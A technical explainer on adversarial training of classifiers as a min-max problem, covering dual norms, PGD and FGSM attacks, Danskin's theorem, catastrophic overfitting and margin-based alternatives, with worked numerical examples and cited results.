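# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and its epigraph and Lagrangian saddle-point form

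## What adversarial training minimises

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's weights (its internal numbers) to make the average error on a set of examples small. Adversarial training adjusts them to keep that error small even after an attacker has altered each example in the most damaging way that a fixed limit allows. This makes training a min-max problem, with a maximisation over the alterations inside a minimisation over the weights. Most implementations alternate between the attack and the weight update. A smaller body of work turns the maximum into constraints (the epigraph form), attaches Lagrange multipliers to them and searches for a saddle point of the resulting function.

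### Ordinary training and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the list of pixel values of an image, and returns a label. A loss function L(w, x, y) measures how badly the classifier with weights w does on input x when the correct label is y. Ideally one would minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over every input the classifier might meet. Nobody knows the distribution of those inputs, so training minimises the average over N known examples instead, as Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, set out:

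min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ, yᵢ)

For example, a two-input linear classifier with weights w = (0.6, 0.8) predicts +1 when w·x = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger the more clearly it is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows. For the input x = (2, 1) with label y = +1, the margin is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and the loss is 0.127.

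A network with a low average loss can still misclassify inputs that lie very close to the examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of the classifier they targeted to zero.

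To train against such changes one must first say which changes count. The perturbation set is the collection of perturbations u that the attacker may add to an input, and it normally contains every u whose norm is at most a budget ε. The norm decides the shape of the set:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, √(u₁² + u₂² + …), so the ℓ2 ball is a disc in two dimensions. The attacker can spend the whole budget on one pixel or spread it thinly.
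- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. Its ball is a square or a box, and the attacker may move every pixel by up to ε at once.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated the ℓ∞ ball by the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel carries no information below 1/255 of the dynamic range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. Many attacks on images also require x + u to be a valid image, with all pixels between 0 and 1. These sets are chosen more for convenience than as a model of human perception. For example, rotating a photograph slightly makes no difference to a human viewer but can be a very large perturbation in either norm.

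### The min-max objective

With a perturbation set in place, adversarial training replaces the loss on each example by the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) ]

For fixed weights w, the inner maximisation searches each example's ball for the perturbation uᵢ that makes the loss largest. This largest loss, as a function of the weights, is the example's robust loss. The outer minimisation then chooses the weights that make the average robust loss over all examples smallest. The order of the two steps matters because the attacker picks each uᵢ knowing w. When the weights change, the worst perturbations generally change too, so a list of bad inputs computed once and added to the training data would soon be out of date.

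Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* that if L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the objective is the share of training examples that an attacker with budget ε can make the model misclassify. This loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so in practice training uses a smooth loss instead, such as the logistic loss.

Averaging over random noise would take less computation than finding the maximum, but it gave little protection against adversarial examples when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST. Networks trained with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Much of this difference arises because, when there are many coordinates, a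 random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. With 784 pixels, a random perturbation of length ε typically changes the output of a linear classifier by only about 1/28 as much as the worst perturbation of that length.

### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation has an exact solution. The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the perturbation that maximises the loss is the one that minimises the margin. A perturbation u changes the margin to y(w·x) + y(w·u), and only the last term depends on u. How negative that term can become is exactly what the dual norm measures. Huang and colleagues define it as

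‖w‖∗ = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of w·v

The ball is symmetric and scales with ε, so the lowest value of y(w·u) is −ε‖w‖∗ for either label. Hence

worst margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗

robust loss = ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖∗))

For the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that w·v is at most ‖w‖₂‖v‖₂, with equality when v points along w. The ℓ2 norm is therefore its own dual, and the worst perturbation, u = −yεw/‖w‖₂, points straight against the weights. In the example, w has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so with a budget of 1 the worst perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the input from (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). The margin drops from 2 to 1 and the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313.

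Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can set each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of u should take its full size ε, with the sign that lowers the margin, so u = −yε sign(w), as *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) explains. This lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), so the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Here that sum is 1.4, and the margin falls to 0.6. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to put the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight.

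| Norm of the budget (ε = 1) | Dual norm of w | Worst u | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no perturbation | – | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| ℓ1 | 0.8 | (0, −1) | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.4 | (−1, −1) | 0.6 | 0.437 |

Attacks with the same ε can differ in strength. In d dimensions, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre, which is 1.4ε here and 28ε for a 784-pixel image. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this growth with dimension. If the weights have average magnitude m, changing each of n inputs by ε can move the output by εmn. Their logistic regression had a 1.6% error rate when telling threes from sevens, which rose to 99% under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

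The formula also gives the budget at which an answer flips, which is the margin divided by the dual norm. For the running example, this is 2 in the ℓ2 norm and about 1.43 in the ℓ∞ norm. Szegedy and colleagues were looking for this quantity when they searched for the smallest change that produces a fixed outcome. Adversarial training instead fixes the size of the change and maximises the loss.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) states a theorem that covers the logistic loss and any other loss that is convex in the model's output and lower semicontinuous (a mild technical condition). The worst loss is either the loss with the output shifted up by ε‖w‖∗ or the loss with the output shifted down by the same amount, whichever is larger. This is because the output runs through an interval as u runs through the ball, and a convex function on an interval is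 largest at one of the ends.

Three small variations on the example show what the objective rewards.

The weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0) both give x = (2, 1) a margin of 2, so their ordinary training losses are equal. Both have length 1, so their ℓ2 robust losses are equal too. But under the ℓ∞ budget, (1, 0) keeps a margin of 1 while (0.6, 0.8) keeps 0.6, because the absolute weights of (1, 0) sum to only 1. The choice of norm therefore changes which classifier has the lower robust loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove more generally for linear logistic regression with an ℓ∞ budget that if some linear classifier correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of the data, gradient descent with any constant step size turns the weights towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. For this single example that direction is (1,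 0), while ordinary training would turn the weights towards (0.894, 0.447), the direction of x itself.

Suppose we add a mirror image, x = (−2, −1) with label −1. Its worst ℓ2 perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), the opposite of the one for the original example. Because the maximum is taken separately for each example, both margins fall to 1 and the average loss is 0.313. An attacker who had to use the same perturbation for both inputs could lower one margin only by raising the other, and the average loss would be at most 0.181.

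The last variation concerns size. Multiply the weights by ten, to (6, 8). The clean margin becomes 20, the ℓ∞ penalty ε‖w‖₁ becomes 14, and the robust loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁶), about 0.002. A regulariser that added ε‖w‖₁ to the loss from outside would charge the full 14. Goodfellow and colleagues drew attention to this difference from ordinary ℓ1 regularisation: in adversarial training the penalty sits inside the loss and fades once the classifier is right by a wide enough margin. (Their printed formula is correct only for y = +1, because it multiplies the penalty by the label; Feng and Paudice give the form that holds for both labels.)

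A deep network has no such formula because its output is not a linear function of u. The inner maximum has to be approximated, usually with a few gradient steps on the input (projected gradient descent, or PGD).

### Where the objective came from

Choosing by the worst case is older than neural networks. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, Wald's 1939 paper already defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. Under the minimax principle, which Wald (1945) named in the title *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, a statistician who does not know the true state of the world chooses the rule whose expected loss in the least favourable state is smallest. How much Wald owed to von Neumann's 1928 game theory is disputed. Wald takes the maximum over states of the world, outside the expected loss, whereas adversarial training takes a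 separate maximum for each example and then averages.

Robust optimisation applied the idea to problems with uncertain data. It assumes that the true data lie in an uncertainty set around the measured values, and finds the solution that minimises the worst-case objective value. In the robust regression that Gambella and colleagues describe, a single maximum ranges over errors in the whole table of inputs. Some of these problems are equivalent to familiar ones. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) recall that least squares against a bounded error matrix is equivalent to least squares (in the unsquared norm) plus a multiple of the length of the weight vector. This is a form of ridge regression, with the penalty outside the loss.

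Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that their training procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, but the objective they used was half clean loss and half loss on perturbed inputs. Two groups wrote out the full min-max problem in November 2015. Huang and colleagues, who posted their first version on 10 November, stated it with a norm ball of fixed radius around each example, and observed that the linear case with logistic loss and an ℓ∞ ball gives the 2014 formula. Shaham and colleagues, who came from robust optimisation, allowed an arbitrary uncertainty set for each example. They conceded that finding the exact inner maximum is intractable in general, and used a single ascent step per update instead. Both groups wrote a sum where the formula above has an average, which doesn't change the best weights.

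Most later papers cite the version by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used an expectation over the data distribution instead of a sum over examples, traced the form back to Wald, and called its two halves "inner maximization" and "outer minimization". They also pointed out an advantage over earlier defences, which had aimed at particular attacks. If the robust loss is small enough, no perturbation in the set can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee covers only that set, and it requires the true maximum, because a weak search can miss damaging perturbations.

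The statement has hardly changed since. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula with a general norm ball, then substitutes a different loss. Feng and Paudice (2026) describe adversarial training as minimising the worst-case loss over a ball around each training instance, typically in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

### Duality gaps and saddle points

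Rewriting this objective with multipliers requires a few ideas from optimisation theory. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex function is global. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, so its local maxima are global. Minimising a convex function or maximising a concave one is therefore more manageable than optimising a general function.

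For a function F(w, u) that one side minimises over w and the other maximises over u, it can matter who chooses first. The max-min inequality holds for every F:

max over u of [ min over w of F(w, u) ] ≤ min over w of [ max over u of F(w, u) ]

The player who chooses second can respond to the other's choice, so choosing second is never worse than choosing first. This follows because, for any fixed w₀ and u₀, the minimum of F(w, u₀) over w is at most F(w₀, u₀), which is at most the maximum of F(w₀, u) over u. The two orders can give different values. For example, take F = (w − u)² with both variables between 0 and 1. If u is chosen first, setting w = u gives a value of 0. If w is chosen first, its best value is 1/2, and setting u to 0 or 1 then gives 1/4.

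A saddle point is a pair (w̄, ū) such that no other w gives a lower F against ū and no other u gives a higher F against w̄. When a saddle point exists, the value is the same whichever variable is chosen first. The classical minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point if F is continuous, convex in w and concave in u, and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The function (w − u)² does not meet these conditions because it is convex rather than concave in u.

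Lagrange multipliers also turn constrained problems into min-max problems. To minimise f(z) subject to g(z) ≤ 0, we form the Lagrangian f(z) + μg(z), which Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes as a weighted sum of the objective and constraint functions. The multiplier μ ≥ 0 sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalised. Maximising the Lagrangian over μ gives f(z) when z satisfies the constraint and infinity when it does not, so the original problem is the min-max of the Lagrangian, as lecture notes from the University of Washington show. Swapping the order of the min and max gives the dual problem, whose value cannot exceed that of the original, by the max-min inequality. Boyd and Vandenberghe stress that this holds for non-convex problems too. The difference between the two values is called the duality gap.

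Suppose the task is to minimise z² subject to z ≥ 1. The minimum is 1, at z = 1. The Lagrangian is z² + μ(1 − z). For a given μ, it is smallest at z = μ/2, where it equals μ − μ²/4. This is largest at μ = 2, where it also equals 1, so the duality gap is zero and the saddle point is z = 1, μ = 2. The multiplier is the rate at which the minimum changes with the limit, so raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 raises the minimum by about 0.02.

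The literature on adversarial training often uses "saddle-point problem" for any min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues apply the term to their objective while noting that it is non-convex in the weights and non-concave in the perturbations, so the classical theorem does not apply. Bao and colleagues use the term in the same way. The running example has no saddle point when the weights are unbounded, although both orders of choice lead to the same limiting value of zero. With the worst ℓ2 perturbation held fixed, so that the input is (1.4, 0.2), doubling the weights raises the margin from 1 back to 2 and lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, and no choice of weights attains the minimum. If the weights may have length at most 1, there is a saddle point at w̄ = (0.894, 0.447) and ū = (−0.894, −0.447), with a margin of 1.236 and a loss of 0.255. The theorem's conditions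 are sufficient but not necessary, and they do not detect this saddle point because the theorem requires the loss to be concave in u, whereas the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in u.

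## Alternating between the attack and the weight update

Training a deep network requires approximating the inner maximum for each batch of examples. The standard procedure fixes the weights and uses a gradient attack to search for perturbations that increase the loss. It then fixes those perturbations and updates the weights by one step.

### One round of the procedure

The loop that Cevher (2023) sets out in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* leaves the choice of attack open. With the usual attack, one round runs as follows:

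1. Draw a batch of training examples and start each perturbation u at a random point of its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(w, x + u, y), and move u uphill by a step of size α.
3. Project u back into the perturbation set. For images, also clip x + u to valid pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed inputs, average it over the batch, and move the weights a small step against it.

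The attack uses the same backpropagation as ordinary training, applied to the input instead of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step moves every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection clips each coordinate separately:

u ← clip(u + α sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε)

Under an ℓ2 budget, the step has length α along the gradient. If u is then longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖u‖₂. For example, a perturbation of (−0.9, −1.2) has length 1.5, so with ε = 1 the projection shrinks it to (−0.6, −0.8).

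This repeated attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss. Cevher calls the name incorrect, while Mądry and colleagues justify it by describing the attack as descent on the negative loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single full-size step, u = ε sign(∇ₓL), from the unperturbed input. This step would maximize the loss exactly if the loss were linear in u.

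FGSM is also exact for the running example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). It reaches the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, (−1, −1), in one step. PGD takes three steps from a random start at (0.3, −0.8) with α = 0.5. The first step leads to (−0.2, −1.3), which clipping changes to (−0.2, −1). The next two give (−0.7, −1) and (−1, −1), where the attack stays.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

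The steps together must be large enough to cross the perturbation set, because a coordinate that starts at one edge of an ℓ∞ box may have to travel 2ε to reach the other. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. Their attack could move a pixel by 14, slightly less than the full width of 16. For the MNIST digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Smaller steps follow a curved loss more closely but need more gradient computations, while very large steps can jump back and forth over a maximum. Sign steps make the step size α easier to choose, because the distance moved does not depend on the size of the gradient.

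A restart runs the attack again from another random point and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, since each example gets a new random start whenever it comes up again. Restarts do strengthen the attack in testing. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

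Those three figures describe the same network, and the true robust accuracy may be lower than all of them. The loss of a deep network is not concave in u, so an attack can stop at a local maximum well below the global one. The perturbation it finds gives only a lower bound on the robust loss. Training then minimises this lower bound, so a small value does not prove that the network is robust.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were far apart, at about the distance expected between random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. They conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their restarts could have missed isolated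 higher maxima.

### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues used this procedure to train a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared it with networks of the same architecture trained in the ordinary way or on FGSM examples. The table gives test accuracy for a budget of 8.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
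| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 8 percentage points. The group called this result "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy also depended on the size of the network. A narrower one reached 43.7% under attack and 79.4% on clean images. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

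These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) tested nine published CIFAR-10 models, and the best kept 70.69% accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats u as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which this is correct. Write the robust loss of one example as φ(w), the maximum of L(w, x + u, y) over u in the perturbation set. The theorem requires that:

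- the perturbation set is compact (closed and bounded), as a norm ball is;
- L is continuous, and differentiable in w for every allowed u;
- the gradient ∇_w L is continuous in w and u together.

Then φ has a derivative in every direction d, given by

φ′(w; d) = max over u* of d · ∇_w L(w, x + u*, y)

where u* ranges over all the maximisers at w. If there is only one maximiser, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply the gradient of the loss at that perturbation:

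∇φ(w) = ∇_w L(w, x + u*, y)

The theorem does not require L to be convex in w or concave in u.

A change in the weights affects the robust loss by changing the loss at the current worst perturbation, u*, and by moving the worst perturbation. The second effect disappears to first order because u* is already a maximiser, so a small move within the set can barely increase the loss.

The running example confirms this. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, the worst margin is w·x − ‖w‖₂. Differentiating this with respect to w gives x − w/‖w‖₂ = (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), which is the perturbed input. Treating u as fixed gives the same answer, because the gradient of a linear margin is the input. The gradient of the loss is then −0.269 × (1.4, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights to about (0.638, 0.805) and lowers the robust loss from 0.313 to 0.299, as expected from the gradient.

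Deep networks do not fully meet the conditions. Many use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero and that training will not land on them in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of the theorem, which covers losses with kinks but still requires at least one truly optimal u.

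PGD does not guarantee an optimal u, and a poor one can stop training. Suppose the inner problem is to maximise wu over u between −1 and 1, which gives |w|. At w = 1, the maximiser is u = 1 and the gradient with respect to w is 1. An attack that returned u = 0 would give a gradient of 0, and the weight would not move. Because of such errors, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, and relies on its good results in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly justified using PGD by arguing that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the weight step makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

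### When there are several worst perturbations

A weight update can raise the robust loss even when the attack finds an exact maximiser. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* with a counterexample in which a step based on an optimal perturbation raises the loss whatever the learning rate.

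The original proof shows that the robust loss rises when the weights move along the gradient at one maximiser. Its error is to infer that the loss must fall when they move the opposite way. That inference holds for a differentiable function, but a maximum over several perturbations can have a kink, where it may rise in both directions. Cevher illustrates this with |w| from above. At w = 0, every u between −1 and 1 is a maximiser. Choosing u = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves w in the negative direction and |w| increases.

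Zero is already the minimum of |w|, so no direction could have lowered it. But the same failure can occur in a classifier whose robust loss can still be lowered. An example is the input (1.5, 0) with label +1, weights (1, 0) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1. The worst margin is 0.5 and the robust loss is 0.474. The second weight is zero, so the second coordinate of the perturbation u doesn't affect the loss, and every u = (−1, s) with s between −1 and 1 is a maximiser.

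Suppose the attack returns (−1, 1), which gives the perturbed input (0.5, 1). A weight step with a learning rate of 0.53 changes the weights to about (1.1, 0.2). The loss at the old perturbation falls to 0.387, but the worst perturbation is now (−1, −1), which reduces the margin to 0.35 and raises the robust loss to 0.533. A smaller learning rate also raises the robust loss, because moving the weights by t × (0.5, 1) changes the worst margin from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.75t, which is lower for every positive t.

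The remedy comes from Danskin's formula, which takes the maximum over all the maximisers. Latorre and colleagues call their method Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi collects a finite number of adversarial examples for the same input and computes the weight gradient at each. It then combines these gradients, with non-negative coefficients that add up to one, to approximate the steepest descent direction. In the example, the inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) get equal coefficients, so their second coordinates cancel. With the same learning rate, the update then gives weights of (1.1, 0) and lowers the robust loss to 0.455.

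Exact ties like this are rare, but near-ties may be common. Cevher's slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, which cover this work, show that attacks on one image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. This matches what Mądry and colleagues found with their restarts.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch). PGD did better on the more common networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they could not explain why. The experiments therefore do not show that DDi should replace PGD. Cevher, who worked on DDi with them, remarks in the 2023 lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

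The small example suggests one possible reason. After the bad step to (1.1, 0.2), the attack finds (−1, −1), and the next ordinary update pushes the second weight back to about −0.02. The robust loss is then 0.443, compared with 0.438 after two DDi steps, so the second update almost undoes the damage from the first. The loss in this example is convex in the weights, so the gradient at one maximiser is a subgradient (the slope of a line that touches the function from below). Subgradient steps of suitably decreasing size are guaranteed to approach the minimum, even if some of them increase the loss. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so for deep networks this is only an analogy.

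### Cheaper attacks: Free and single-step training

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With 7 steps, one weight update takes 8 forward-backward passes instead of 1. Two kinds of shortcut reduce this computation.

Free adversarial training reuses gradients. A backward pass can produce the gradients for the input and the weights together, at little extra cost, but PGD training discards the weight gradient at every attack step. Free training uses both. It updates the perturbation and the weights after each pass, then replays the same batch several times while carrying the perturbation over. To keep the total cost close to that of ordinary training, it reduces the number of passes over the data by the same factor. The drawback is that the attack never sees a fixed network: each perturbation comes partly from gradients of earlier weights. (Saddle-point methods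 also update both sides together, and add multipliers.)

Single-step training keeps the alternation but replaces PGD with FGSM, so a weight update takes only 2 passes. It can give good results for a while and then collapse, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In a run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network remained robust to the FGSM examples used for training.

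Robey and colleagues saw the same pattern with FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Their best checkpoint, chosen by its performance on held-out data, kept 42.64% accuracy under 10-step PGD, close to the 46.74% for a network trained with PGD. By the end of training, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD had fallen to 1.49%, while its accuracy under FGSM was still 94.22%. Stopping early therefore preserved most of the benefit, but choosing when to stop required a stronger attack than FGSM.

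In the 2017 table, the FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed images correctly but only 90.3% of clean ones, so the perturbation was helping it. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking, in which the network learns to recognise the restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label.

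A strongly curved loss can produce this effect. Suppose the loss along one input coordinate is 1 + sin(1.5πu), with u between −1 and 1. The slope at u = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to u = 1, where the loss is 0, lower than the clean loss of 1. PGD with steps of 1/3 stops after one step, at u = 1/3, where the loss is 2. Weight updates that lower the loss only at the FGSM point can produce a surface like this without making the rest of the perturbation set safer.

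### Recent work on the collapse

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found actual training examples of this kind, whose loss fell when the attack was supposed to raise it. A few were already present before the collapse. The thesis proposes a regulariser that discourages such examples, and reports that it prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation.

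This warning sign does not appear in an ordinary training log, because detecting abnormal examples requires comparing each example's loss before and after the attack, and a log usually records only averages. It is therefore compatible with *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, which found no consistent precursor in epoch-by-epoch logs. For a closer view, that paper repeated FGSM training and saved the weights and a moving average of them every 100 batches. It attributes the collapse to a gradual drift of the weights in a direction that does not show up in the training objective.

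*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern (the trigger) instead of the object in the image. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger, which would explain why accuracy can be higher with the perturbation than without it. This explanation resembles label leaking, but it also connects the collapse to research on backdoor attacks and on data altered so that networks cannot learn from it.

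Most proposed remedies change how the single step is taken. *SORA* (2026) groups many of them into methods that add randomness and methods that adapt the step size. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse. Later work used larger noise and did not clip the result back to the budget. Other methods choose a separate step size for each example or start from perturbations saved earlier in training.

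Adding random noise does not always prevent single-step training from collapsing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a recipe that combined noise with a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the step. With an FGSM step, training collapsed on one of three random seeds. Replacing the sign step with one based on a different norm gave 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took 1.42 times as much computation as plain FGSM training. The best single-step method in the same comparison reached 50.10%. Single-step training can therefore produce useful robustness, but three seeds are too few to estimate how often a recipe will fail.

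### Should the attacker and the trainer share a loss?

Robey and colleagues object to the min-max problem itself, so their criticism would apply even if PGD always found the true maximum. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the argument. The goal is a low classification error (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), but training replaces this error with a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The logistic loss is the two-class form of the cross-entropy.

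With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimising it is a reasonable way to reduce the error. But maximising it may not increase the error. Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes, where the first is correct. The probabilities (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) give the right answer with a loss of 1.35, while (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) give a wrong answer with a loss of 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first outcome over the second and fail to cause an error.

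Robey and colleagues also give an example of this happening within a perturbation set. A linear classifier gives three classes the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁) and predicts the class with the highest score. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be at most 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It changes the scores from (1, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0, 0), so the prediction is still correct. A perturbation of about (0.57, 0.57) changes the original scores to about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the prediction becomes the third class. This perturbation causes an error even though its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.92 compared with 0.97 for the first.

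They propose that the attacker should maximise the negative margin instead, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class:

M_j(u) = f_j(x + u) − f_y(x + u)

If the largest margin over all wrong classes j and all allowed u is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. Maximising the margin therefore solves the attacker's original problem exactly, and gradient methods can be used to do it. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation, so the game is no longer zero-sum because the attacker and trainer optimise different functions.

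Robey and colleagues' algorithm, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), runs a separate gradient attack for each wrong class, projects after every step, and keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin. BETA-AT then updates the weights at that perturbation. They compared BETA-AT with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives test accuracy for the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and for the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

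| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT and PGD training differ most clearly in their last checkpoints. PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, a slower process than catastrophic overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declines. BETA-AT showed almost no decline, which Robey and colleagues take as evidence that the shared loss causes robust overfitting. But the size of BETA-AT's advantage depends on the attack used to measure it. With 10-step training, it finished 5.6 percentage points ahead under PGD-40 and only 1.5 points ahead under APGD.

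The case against the shared loss is weaker at the best checkpoints, where the two 10-step methods are almost equally accurate under attack. Early stopping thus removes most of the benefit, although BETA-AT keeps a small lead on clean images. BETA also needs more computation, because ten classes require nine attacks for each example. Under APGD, the 20-step version is less than one point more accurate than PGD training, but it uses about 18 times as many attack steps. The experiment also does not isolate the cause of robust overfitting, since BETA-AT changes both the attacker's objective and the amount of searching.

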